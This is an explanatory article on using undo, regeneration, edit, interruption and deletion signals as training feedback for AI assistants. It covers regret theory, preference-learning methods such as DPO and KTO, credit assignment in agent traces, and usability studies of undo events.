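# Regret, undo and retraction signals as training feedback for AI assistants

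## The signals and what regret means

Reversal signals are records of people undoing, discarding or stopping something an AI assistant did for them. Examples include undoing a change to a file, asking for an answer again, deleting a conversation, pressing stop halfway through, and returning something the assistant helped them buy. Developers could train models on these signals, because a reversal seems to show dissatisfaction without anyone having to ask for feedback. However, a model trained to cause fewer reversals may cause just as much regret as before, because people also reverse things for reasons other than regret, and some of what they regret can't be reversed.

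### How assistants learn from preferences

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts as a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. This training alone doesn't make it helpful, so developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two outputs for the same request and a person picks the better one, which gives a preference pair. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, on many such pairs until it gives the preferred outputs a higher score, called the reward, than the rejected ones. The assistant then answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No person checks these new answers, so a mistake in the original preference labels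 can become a recurring behavior in the assistant. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the preference pairs, using a different loss function.

Most of that raw material has come from paid annotators. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that annotation is expensive, that people wouldn't compare two answers unpaid, and that the labels typically need a quality check. A person who fixes an assistant's email draft does it because they need the email, so Misra and colleagues assume that the edits are of reasonable quality. They add that users often can't spell out their preferences in a prompt and may not even be aware of them, so the assistant has to learn them from what users do.

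Developers could simply ask users for ratings, but asking interrupts people, which is why Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback already present in conversation logs. OpenAI does train ChatGPT on conversations unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. (It doesn't follow that OpenAI trains on clicks of the undo or regenerate button.)

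Implicit feedback is information about preferences that comes from normal use rather than from requested ratings. Much of it is verbal. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets something else, and writes back "I said YES or NO only." Liu and colleagues sort negative messages into rephrased requests, complaints with a correction, complaints without one, and requests for something the answer left out. Reversal signals are also implicit feedback, but they are actions, which usually come without an explanation.

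### The reversal signals

Undo, or rollback, is the clearest of these signals. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves the user's code before every prompt. The user can later open a list of past prompts and rewind the code, the conversation or both. Each restore point carries the identifier of a user message, according to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*. A log of rewinds would therefore show which request the user went back to, and whether they undid the code changes, the conversation or both.

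A log of rewinds would miss some of the changes that users undo. Rewinding doesn't reverse changes that the agent made to files through shell commands, or most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts). Users have to undo those another way, such as with the version-control program Git. A rewind also doesn't necessarily mean that something went wrong, because Anthropic recommends checkpoints for trying out alternative approaches as well as for recovering from mistakes.

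Regeneration is a request for another answer to the same prompt. Cloudscape Design System's *Response regeneration* (2025), guidance from Amazon Web Services for people who build chat interfaces, describes a button that resubmits exactly the same input. The answer differs because the model picks its words partly at random. The new answer replaces the old one, and the system removes all later messages. If the user types "try again" instead, the system treats it as a new prompt.

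The button therefore produces two outputs for the same request, but a preference pair also needs a label marking the better one. The click doesn't establish that the second answer was better, and the user may be unable to return to the first. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, ZhurinovBeket described using the button to collect several versions and choose among them, and complained that the earlier ones now vanish. A reply confirmed that the new response replaces the old one.

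An edit leaves the fullest record because it takes back part of an output and supplies a replacement. Misra and colleagues work with triples of the context, the assistant's response and the user's edited version. They measure how much the user changed by edit distance, which is essentially the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the response into the edited version.

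Users can also edit an earlier message, which discards the answer to it. *ChatGPT Export Format*, the documentation of a third-party conversion tool, describes exported ChatGPT histories as a branching graph. Each edit starts a new branch, and a pointer marks the branch in use, so a discarded answer can survive in the file on another branch. The old and new answers make an awkward preference pair, though, because they respond to different requests.

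When a user deletes a conversation, the developer tends to lose the text that would explain the deletion. Anthropic promises in *Updates to our consumer terms* not to use deleted Claude conversations for future training. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, except those that OpenAI has already separated from the account or needs to keep for security or legal obligations. A developer might still count deletions. Losing the text seems right on privacy grounds, but it makes deletion a poor training signal.

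When a user interrupts an answer, the software can keep the unfinished text and the point where the user stopped it. In the Cloudscape Design System pattern, the send button becomes a stop button while the model works, and the user can regenerate the answer immediately after stopping it. The guidance gives the example of a user who sees an answer becoming too technical and stops it.

A later reversal happens after the conversation has ended, such as when a programmer reverts code that a team had already merged into its main version, or a shopper returns a purchase. The record is in someone else's system. A revert in Git creates a new entry that by default identifies the one it cancels, and a return appears in the shop's order history. Before either can be used to train an assistant, someone has to connect it to the right conversation, perhaps weeks afterwards, and rule out the many reasons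 unrelated to the assistant why people revert code or return purchases.

### What regret is

Suppose a project manager asks an assistant to write and send an email telling a client that a delivery will be two weeks late. She could have telephoned instead. The client takes offence. Does she regret the email?

Economists gave this a precise form in 1982. In the regret theory of Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, what a person gets from a choice depends on its outcome and also on what the rejected option would have brought in the same circumstances:

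$$m_{ij} = c_{ij} + R(c_{ij} - c_{kj})$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the plain value of option $i$ if state $j$ occurs, $c_{kj}$ is the value of the rejected option $k$ in that state, and $R$ is an increasing function of $c_{ij} - c_{kj}$ with $R(0) = 0$. Suppose an email to a client who takes offence is worth 2 to the manager and a phone call would have been worth 6. She ends up with 2 plus $R(-4)$, which is less than 2, and the shortfall is her regret. Had the email turned out better than the call, $R$ would have been positive, which Loomes and Sugden called rejoicing. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) independently reached a similar idea and proposed that people who foresee regret will give up some money to avoid it.

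Psychologists add self-blame to the definition of regret. In *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007) write that people feel regret only when another decision would have been better and they were at least partly responsible for the one they made. Regret comes with a strong wish to undo what happened. If somebody else caused the bad outcome, people are more likely to feel disappointment or anger. In an example the paper takes from Janet Landman, a child is disappointed when the Tooth Fairy forgets a tooth, while the parents regret it.

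An assistant blurs that line, because the manager didn't write the email but did decide to delegate it. It is therefore useful here to define regret a little more widely than the psychologists do, as a person's judgement that they would have been better off if they or the assistant had acted differently. This judgement may or may not lead to a reversal signal. Zeelenberg and Pieters argue that people who cannot undo a regretted decision manage, deny or suppress the feeling. They also cite their own 1999 study of dissatisfied service customers, in which regret predicted switching to another provider and disappointment predicted complaining. If AI assistants resemble other services in this respect, some of the most regretful users will leave without pressing undo or any other button.

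*The Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1995) reviewed evidence that actions cause more regret in the short term and failures to act cause more in the long run. *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998) linked regretted actions to "hot" emotions such as anger, and regretted inactions to wistfulness and despair.

People tend to regret actions more in the short term and inactions more in the long term, but the effect is probably smaller than its fame suggests. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) reports answers from 2,600 visitors to a Chicago science museum. Of those who thought about the last few days, 58% were more troubled by something they had done than by something they had failed to do, compared with 51% of those who looked back on their whole lives. In the original experiment, which had only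 32 participants, 84% regretted an inaction more over the long term. Richardson and Gilovich call their result a partial replication and suspect that many of the visitors were young. For assistants, an undo button can capture only the short-term half of the pattern, because users can't undo something the assistant never did.

Regret also depends on which alternatives a person can see. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues had people bet on one of 36 numbers, sometimes with a few "hot" numbers on display. In a study of 98 people, participants reported about 3.7 points more regret on a 100-point scale when a hot number they had passed over won than when they lost with no hot numbers shown. A smaller study found a difference in the same direction, but its result was also consistent with no effect. Longer lists of hot numbers produced less regret than short ones.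 These effects are small and come from a gambling game played for pennies, but they suggest that showing two drafts side by side could produce regret that a single draft would not, even with no change in the quality of the writing.

People don't always regret decisions that turn out badly. *Debt-related regret and well-being in people resolving problem debts* found that many people in debt expressed no regret for their bad financial decisions, even among those who accepted that the decisions had contributed to the debt.

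### Two technical meanings of the word

Machine-learning researchers use "regret" for something that nobody has to feel. It is the gap between how a system performed and how the best available policy would have performed, added up over time. (A policy is a rule for choosing outputs.) For an assistant whose drafts users edit, Misra and colleagues write it as

$$\text{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ J_\beta(\pi_t) - J_\beta(\pi_\star^\beta) \right]$$

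where $\pi_t$ is the policy in use at round $t$, $\pi_\star^\beta$ is the best one, and $J_\beta$ is the expected edit cost plus a penalty for straying from the original model. Leave the penalty aside, and suppose that the assistant's emails need 12 edits on average where the best policy's would need 9. After 100 emails its regret is 300. The two meanings can come apart completely. The best policy has zero regret by definition, and yet some clients take offence at any email about a late delivery, and the manager may well wish she had telephoned.

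*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) uses the technical notion of regret to explain how people compare behaviour. RLHF research on sequences of actions had commonly assumed that people prefer whichever sequence collects more reward. The paper proposes that they prefer the one with less regret, meaning the total amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones available. For example, in one unfinished attempt at the manager's task, the assistant has found the client's address, and in another it has opened last year's invoices. If only a delivered email earns reward, both attempts have earned nothing so far, so under the older assumption people would have no preference between them. Under the regret model, they would prefer the attempt that found the address. The model doesn't require anyone to feel regret or reverse an action.

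### Four cases and one email

Regret and reversal can each occur without the other, and all four combinations are possible with the late-delivery email. Suppose the assistant sends it through Gmail. *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (Levine, 2023) explains that people can cancel a message for five seconds after sending it by default, or for up to 30 if they change a setting.

A manager sees that the assistant has promised a client a discount without her approval, and she clicks undo as the message goes out. The draft reopens, and the log can record what she cancelled and how fast. This is regret with reversal, the case that makes these signals attractive as training data.

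Or she doesn't look until the next morning, when the client writes back to accept the discount. Now she regrets sending the message but can't take it back. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns its Gmail users that there is no other way to recall a message after the cancellation period. She may ask the assistant to help with an apology, and someone reading the log carelessly would count that as a satisfied user returning.

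Users can also reverse an output without regretting it. A user might regenerate a good draft before sending it, to see how a warmer version would sound, or regenerate because the first attempt failed on a server error. In *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user complained that after they regenerated because of server trouble, ChatGPT asked whether the new response was better or worse than one they had never seen.

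A reversal signal is a false alarm when the output wasn't at fault, even when the user's regret is real. If the manager cancels the email because she forgot to give the assistant the new schedule, the draft was fine and she regrets her own omission.

In the remaining case, the manager neither reverses her choice nor regrets it. Usually this means the email worked, but it can also mean that the client took the next order elsewhere and she never learned why. She doesn't regret her choice yet because she hasn't judged that she would have been better off choosing differently, but she would regret it if she found out.

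A log of undo clicks separates only two groups, the emails she cancelled and the ones she didn't. The share she cancels is

$$P(\text{reversal}) = P(\text{reversal} \mid \text{regret})\,P(\text{regret}) + P(\text{reversal} \mid \text{no regret})\,P(\text{no regret})$$

Suppose she regrets 10 emails out of 100 and catches 6 of them in time, and also cancels 4 of the other 90. The log contains 10 reversals. A developer who treats every reversal as regret will mark 4 acceptable emails as bad and 4 regretted ones as good. Now suppose a new version of the assistant writes emails whose problems take longer to notice, so she catches only 2 of the 10 she regrets. Reversals fall by 40%, from 10 to 6, although she still regrets 10 emails.

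## How a reversal becomes training data

Turning a reversal into training data takes five steps. Software logs an event, such as a click on the regenerate button. A program attributes the event to one of the assistant's outputs and gives that output a label, such as "worse than the draft that replaced it". A loss function converts the label into a number that is high when the model's probabilities conflict with the label. Finally, an update adjusts the model's weights to lower that number, either from a stored batch or, as at the AI code editor Cursor, continually from live use. Most problems start with the attribution and the label, because both are guesses about what a person meant, while the loss and the update are ordinary machine learning.

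Regeneration is the easiest case. Suppose the project manager asks for an email about the late delivery, clicks "regenerate" on the first draft and sends the second. Only the first draft was on her screen when she clicked, so there is little doubt about which one she discarded. If the log holds the request and both drafts, a developer can label the second draft as better and train on the pair.

### Training on pairs

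Preference training usually starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for the results of paired comparisons. Each output $y$ to a request $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

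The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula therefore allows for mistakes, which become rarer as the difference in quality grows.

A developer can fit a separate reward model to this formula, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without one. Let $\pi$ be the assistant's policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model it started from, and $\beta$ the strength of RLHF's penalty for drift. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for an output is

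$$g(y) = \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$$

The best policy under that penalty satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the request, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The assistant's own probabilities can then stand in for the reward. For a kept draft $y_w$ and a discarded draft $y_l$, the loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) is

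$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w) - \beta\, g(y_l)\big)$$

Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.63 once the kept draft is twice as likely as it was and the discarded one is half as likely.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the kept draft and lowers that of the discarded one. The update is larger when the model's implied rewards rank the discarded draft higher. This helps if the labels are right. But if the manager actually liked the discarded draft better, and the model already ranks it higher, DPO treats that correct ranking as an error and gives the pair extra weight.

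In Rafailov and colleagues' method, people compare two answers from the same model. Regenerating an answer also produces two to compare, but nobody sets them side by side. If someone regenerates four times and keeps the fifth answer, that answer can be paired with each of the four rejected ones, but all four labels come from a single decision to stop.

### Training on single outputs

An undo often leaves no better version to compare with the one that was undone. If the manager cancels the email and telephones instead, there is no better email to pair with the cancelled one. Developers can have a model write a replacement afterwards, as Liu and colleagues did for chat answers that drew complaints, or use a loss function that doesn't need paired examples.

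Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed such a loss. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. It needs only a mark on each output, desirable or undesirable. With the same $g(y)$ as in DPO, the value of an output is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(\beta(g(y) - z_0)) & \text{if desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(\beta(z_0 - g(y))) & \text{if undesirable} \end{cases}$$

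and the loss is $\lambda_D - v$ or $\lambda_U - v$. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model has drifted from its starting point overall. Training therefore gains nothing from a blunt change that raises the probability of a good output and moves everything else along with it. It has to pick out what distinguishes the good output.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for uneven data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the total weight of the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. In a log of 100 emails with 10 cancellations, each cancelled email should count for six to nine times as much as a kept one. If four of those cancellations are false alarms, those four emails also get the extra weight.

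KTO did well in the original tests, even with lopsided data. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples for a 7-billion-parameter model, and KTO still beat DPO. In another test, they kept one output per request, which cut the data by 72%. The resulting model's answers beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, although the margins of error overlap.

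"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends KTO for outputs marked good or bad, especially when one mark is much more common than the other, and DPO for preference pairs with little noise. KTO largely ignores an example when the model's implied reward strongly contradicts its mark. This protects against mislabelled examples, but it can also make the model ignore difficult examples it needs to learn from. The paper's tests mostly split existing preference datasets into single outputs, so they don't show how KTO handles marks that come from undo clicks, although the format of reversal logs seems to suit it. KTO also needs desirable examples, and a log of reversals contains none unless the developer assumes that whatever users kept was good.

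### Three uses of an edit

Suppose the assistant writes "The delivery will be late." and the manager changes it to "The delivery will be two weeks late." Misra and colleagues show that an edit like this can serve as three kinds of training data.

| Use of the edit | What training does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text to imitate | Makes the edited version more likely | Copies half-finished edits |
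| Preference pair | Runs DPO with the edited version as the better output | Needs logs that cover the outputs a better policy would produce |
| Cost | Learns to predict edit distance, then steers away from outputs with a high predicted cost | Depends on how hard the cost is to predict |

The manager's edit counts as 2, because she inserted two words. In their experiments, Misra and colleagues divide this number by the length of the assistant's response, so a score above 1 means that the edits outnumbered the words and punctuation marks in the original.

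They also prove how much data each use requires. Their proofs for imitation and preference pairs assume that users edit towards better text more often than away from it, in a fixed ratio set by how likely the best policy is to write each version. They also assume that a user turns any response into the best possible one with a probability of at least $\gamma$. With enough data, imitation falls short of the best policy by at most

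$$\epsilon + O\big((1-\gamma)\, D(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_\star)\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the original model and the best policy. The error $\epsilon$ shrinks as edits accumulate, but the other term doesn't. A model that imitates people who stop halfway will stop halfway too.

The bound for DPO has no such leftover term, because a half-finished edit is still better than the original. The number of edits DPO needs grows with a coverage coefficient, which is large when the logged pairs provide little information about the outputs a new policy might produce. The bound for learning from cost grows with the complexity of the cost function and with how rarely the original model writes what the best policy would. In all three bounds, halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many edits.

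The fixed-ratio assumption can fail. For example, if the client moves the delivery date after the assistant has written a correct email, the manager will edit the date, and the logged pair will wrongly mark the original email as a bad response to the request.

To test imitation and DPO, Misra and colleagues used a language model as the user. They gave it hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a formal closing, and had it edit 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. A "strong" user enforced every preference in each edit, while a "weak" user enforced a random few. They tested every trained model on 200 new requests from a strong user. They did not test learning from cost because it was hard to implement.

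They also tried two ways of combining the methods. An early ensemble adds the imitation loss to the DPO loss and trains one model. A late ensemble keeps several trained models and chooses one for each request. It favors the model whose responses have needed the fewest edits but occasionally tries the others. The table gives the average edit cost, where lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
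|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation did much worse on summaries when it learned from half-finished edits. DPO was the best method for emails, but on summaries it could be worse than no training at all. The DPO and early-ensemble models also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues cut off the repetition before scoring. The late ensemble had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, at 0.159, but the early ensemble was almost the same, at 0.161. Combining methods therefore seems to be a good way to limit the risk of relying on a bad one. However, the users were simulated and had fixed tastes, so the ranking might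 well change with real users.

### When an edit is only an improvement

Imitation needs edits that come close to the best possible text. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, ask for much less. In coactive learning, the edited text $\bar{y}$ only has to be better than the draft $y$ on average. They express the quality of the feedback as a fraction $\alpha$ of the possible improvement:

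$$R(\bar{y}) - R(y) \geq \alpha\,\big(R(y^*) - R(y)\big) - \xi$$

Here $R$ is the user's own hidden reward, $y^*$ is the best possible text and $\xi$ is how far an edit falls short of the standard. If a draft is worth 4, the best text is worth 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.25, then an edited version worth 5.5 is good enough. The technical regret after $T$ edits obeys

$$\text{average regret} \leq \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t + \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{\alpha T}$$

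where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the total error in learning which of two texts is better. Feedback that is half as informative doubles the bound but doesn't stop the learning.

Tucker and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, CoRLL, which applies DPO to a stream of improved drafts. They simulated the users with an expert model. The summaries improved even when that model rewrote only the last five tokens (words or pieces of words). After conventional training, in which the simulated user picks between two of the assistant's drafts, GPT-4 preferred the assistant's summaries to those of the untrained model 56% of the time. After training with CoRLL, it preferred them 67% of the time, with or without noise in the feedback.

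In a smaller experiment on film reviews, CoRLL still learned with about 40% of the pairs mislabelled, but most of the wrong labels were near misses. The simulation generally created them by picking the best available text that was still worse than the draft. The error is much larger when a manager cancels an excellent email because her plans have changed, and this experiment doesn't show that CoRLL would still learn with many errors that large.

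An assistant can learn from edits without any change to the model's weights. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework called PRELUDE, in which a language model describes in words the preference that would explain an edit. The paper's method, CIPHER, stores these descriptions, retrieves those from similar past requests and adds them to the next prompt. Users can read and correct the descriptions. The underlying model also remains the same one its developer tested for safety.

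Across 200 requests from a user simulated by GPT-4, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. When Gao and colleagues ignored the context of each edit, inferring one preference from the early edits and applying it to every summary, the edit distance rose by about a third, although results varied widely between runs. In a small check with seven people, CIPHER's summaries beat those of the best competing method in 73% of comparisons.

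### An act as a choice among alternatives

All these methods need to know what an act is evidence of. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, answer this by treating every act as a choice. The developer lists the options $\mathcal{C}$ that were open to the person and works out what would have followed from each one, written $\psi(c)$. People are then more likely to choose options that lead to better results:

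$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\kappa\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so an edit is treated as a choice between the original and the edited text. The framework also draws attention to the options that never appear in a log.

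Jeon and colleagues interpret switching off a robot as a choice between the robot stopping where it is and carrying on. By the same reasoning, someone who stops an assistant halfway through an answer prefers the partial answer to the full one they expected. They may have been happy with the part they received, so a developer who labels it as bad can penalize text the person liked instead of the continuation they wanted to avoid.

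The same reasoning applies to regeneration. Suppose the manager's first draft is worth 5 to her. She regenerates it, hoping for an 8, and gets a 4. The first draft is gone and she has a meeting in two minutes, so she sends the second. She could instead have tried again, written the email herself or sent nothing, but she couldn't have sent the first draft. The log still yields a preference pair that ranks the second draft above the first. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who saw both drafts side by side would choose the second only 27% of the time.

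Jeon and colleagues add that users also choose which type of feedback to give. Discarding a draft that the user could have edited suggests that fixing it would have taken more effort than starting again. They also warn that a developer who is wrong about which options the user had may infer the wrong reward.

### The cost of undoing

Undoing takes effort, and the size of that effort determines how much a reversal signal means. Let $L$ be the user's loss from keeping an output, compared with what they would have after undoing it. Let $k$ be the cost of undoing, in the same units. A user who picks the better option follows a threshold rule:

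$$\text{undo if } L > k, \qquad \text{keep if } L \leq k$$

When a user undoes an output, the loss from keeping it would have been at least as great as the trouble of removing it. If the user keeps the output, we learn only that any loss is no greater than that trouble, so the output may be excellent or it may be flawed but slightly too much trouble to remove.

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a program. Seventy are fine, 20 will each waste 10 minutes of the programmer's time, and 10 will each waste an hour. If undoing a change takes six seconds, the programmer reverses all 30 bad ones, and each change that remains wastes at most six seconds. If undoing takes 45 minutes because other work now depends on the changes, the programmer reverses only the 10 worst and keeps 90, including 20 bad ones. A developer who marks every kept change as desirable for KTO would be wrong about 22% of them.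 But a reversal is stronger evidence that a change was bad when undoing takes 45 minutes, because it implies that keeping the change would have wasted even more time.

Real users follow this rule less consistently. Jeon and colleagues' formula allows for this by making the probability of an undo $\sigma(\kappa(L - k))$. With $\kappa$ at 0.2 per minute, a programmer would reverse a 10-minute mistake about 88% of the time when undoing takes six seconds, and about 0.1% of the time when it takes 45 minutes. When undoing takes that long, people keep nearly everything, so the fact that they kept a change is almost no evidence about whether it contains a 10-minute mistake. A training method built on this formula would give such a change little weight, while standard KTO would weight it the same as any other desirable example.

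Both versions assume that users know the loss when they decide. If a programmer hasn't noticed a mistake, it doesn't affect the decision, however much damage it does later.

Cost isn't the only reason why people differ in how readily they act. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals of approval such as copying an answer. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. Wang and colleagues write the logged event as a product:

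$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the answer, $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to act, and $Y$ is 1 only if both are. An uncopied answer may be one that the user disliked, or one that they liked and simply read. The same equation can describe reversals if $Y^*$ stands for dislike, but only without false alarms, since it leaves no room for undoing something the user liked.

Wang and colleagues train one estimator for how likely a user is to like an answer and another for how likely they are to act on it if they do. They use both to divide the uncopied answers into probable likes and dislikes. They prove that this removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are correct, but the log alone isn't enough to confirm that. If users copy 30% of some type of answer, they may like 30% of those answers and copy every one they like, or like them all and copy 30%. A developer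 needs outside evidence to tell these cases apart, such as occasionally asking users what they thought.

### Which action did the user undo?

Attributing a reversal to a specific action is much harder when the assistant is an agent. For example, a programmer asks for a bug fix, and the agent takes 20 actions. It reads files, runs tests, fixes the bug in action 12, and in action 15 rewrites a configuration file that nobody asked it to touch. The programmer then rewinds to the point before the request. The log records only one reversal, and any of the 20 actions could have caused it.

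Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several attempts at the same request, compares each attempt's score with the group average and gives every step of an attempt the same credit. The bug fix in action 12 would therefore receive the same penalty as the rewritten configuration file. *TRIAGE* (2026) argues that useful steps in a failed attempt shouldn't receive the full penalty, and that harmful steps in a successful one shouldn't be rewarded. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) points out that under this uniform credit, if a tool call fails and the agent's next call succeeds, the recovery is still penalized whenever the final answer is wrong.

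Averaging over many attempts at the same request partly corrects for penalties on good steps in failed attempts, because those steps also appear in attempts that succeed. But users seldom run a request several times and judge each result, so a log of rewinds contains few repeated attempts to average.

*TrajEvolve* (2026) tests which steps mattered in a successful attempt by removing one at a time and replaying the rest. In a simulated household task, the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table, and the replay showed that its four steps searching two drawers were unnecessary. A developer could replay a coding session in much the same way, but would need an automatic test for success. That test could not show whether the programmer would still have wanted to rewind.

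A single early mistake may also cause many of the later ones, so *ProAS* (2026) prioritizes suppressing the steps followed by the largest number of unproductive actions. *My FAULT* (2026) checked its method against a language model that read 300 failed attempts and picked the decisive error in each. The method gave its heaviest penalty to that step in only 82 attempts (27%). It still did clearly better than random ranking, and the language model's choices could be wrong too.

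In a conversation, the agent's work can at least be divided at the user's messages. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, attribute each user reaction to everything the agent did since the user's previous message. In their simulated customer-service conversations, confirming a proposal counts as $+1$ and challenging it as $-1$. They add this to the usual score for completing the task. Average success across nine test domains rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model, with the largest gains in telecom support.

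When Zhao and colleagues shifted every reaction by one block of actions, the gain disappeared, so the timing of a reaction seems to carry information. They still only assume that the latest block caused the reaction. A user's change of mind also counts as $-1$, even if the agent had nothing to do with it. The simulator labels each reaction as it produces it, which real users don't do. Every action within a block receives the same credit, so the programmer's rewind would still penalize all 20.

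## Why users undo, regenerate, interrupt or delete

Even when a developer knows which output a user reversed, the right label depends on why, and a click doesn't record the reason. The best evidence about users' reasons comes from studies that asked people to explain their reversals soon afterwards. There are few of these, and the most careful ones are about drawing and photo-editing software from before AI assistants existed.

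### Undo and erase

Software designers have long wanted a cheap way to find usability problems, which are places where a program makes a task harder than it should be. *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems* (Akers, Simpson and colleagues, 2009) tested whether undo could help locate them in Google SketchUp, a 3D modeling program. *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications* (Akers, Jeffries and colleagues, 2012) reported that study again and added a second one with Adobe Photoshop.

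The SketchUp study used data from 35 people, from complete beginners to experts. After some training and ten minutes of practice, each spent 15 minutes modeling a bridge or a room. The software logged every undo and erase, and participants could press a button to report a problem. Right afterwards, they watched 20-second clips of their screen around each event and explained to another participant what had led to it. A researcher then decided whether each clip showed a usability problem, and counted the event as a false alarm if it didn't.

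| Program | Event | Episodes with a usable explanation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SketchUp | Undo | 129 | 0 |
| SketchUp | Erase | 103 | 63 (61%) |
| SketchUp | Self-report | 92 | 1 (1%) |
| Photoshop | Undo | 102 | 5 (4.9%) |
| Photoshop | Self-report | 96 | 3 (3.1%) |

Undo and erase in SketchUp had a combined false alarm rate of 27%, but all of the false alarms came from erasing. People erased extra lines that SketchUp had drawn as a by-product of normal modeling, and temporary lines that they had drawn themselves to align things. Similarly, a programming agent might add messages to a program to track down a bug, and the programmer might delete them once the bug is fixed. That deletion wouldn't mean that the messages were a mistake. A developer who pools every kind of reversal into one count would mix strong evidence with weak evidence.

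The five false alarms in Photoshop were more varied. Two people were experimenting to learn what the software did. Another cleared a selection to see the picture better, then used undo to bring it back. One rushed and made a mistake after being told to stop, and the last case came from a fault in the study's reporting button.

Undo also revealed problems that people didn't report. In SketchUp, undo and erase together revealed 23 of the 25 severe problems, and self-reports revealed 22. In Photoshop, each method revealed 14 of 19. When participants explained why they hadn't reported a problem that had made them backtrack, the most common reason was that they blamed themselves (30 of 52 explanations in SketchUp and 19 of 49 in Photoshop), even though the researchers had stressed that they were testing the software, not the participants. Reversal signals therefore have an advantage over ratings,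 because someone who thinks they wrote a bad prompt may not click thumbs-down but may still undo the result.

The events alone were much less useful for working out what had gone wrong. In an earlier trial with 54 people, two SketchUp designers watched the clips without any explanation from the participants. They judged that nearly half the clips probably showed a usability problem, but couldn't tell what it was. Having participants explain the clips to another person helped enough, but having them think aloud while working or talk to the computer afterwards did not. Even with explanations to another person, Akers and colleagues had to discard 22% of the Photoshop episodes because the explanation was unclear or the participant couldn't remember. An undo may therefore be good evidence that an assistant did something wrong without showing a developer what to change.

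There are good reasons not to expect such low false alarm rates with AI assistants. The researchers gave participants exact goals, down to the height of a doorway, because people with open goals might undo something when they changed their minds. Akers and colleagues warn that people without a clear goal may backtrack to explore alternatives, and the 2009 paper advises against extending its conclusions to natural settings. Requests to an assistant are often open. A manager who asks for "a friendly email" may not know how friendly she wants it until she has seen two versions. The participants were also undoing their own actions, not an assistant's work. False alarms are probably rarer for a bug fix with a clear test of success than for a piece of writing, but these two studies can't establish that.

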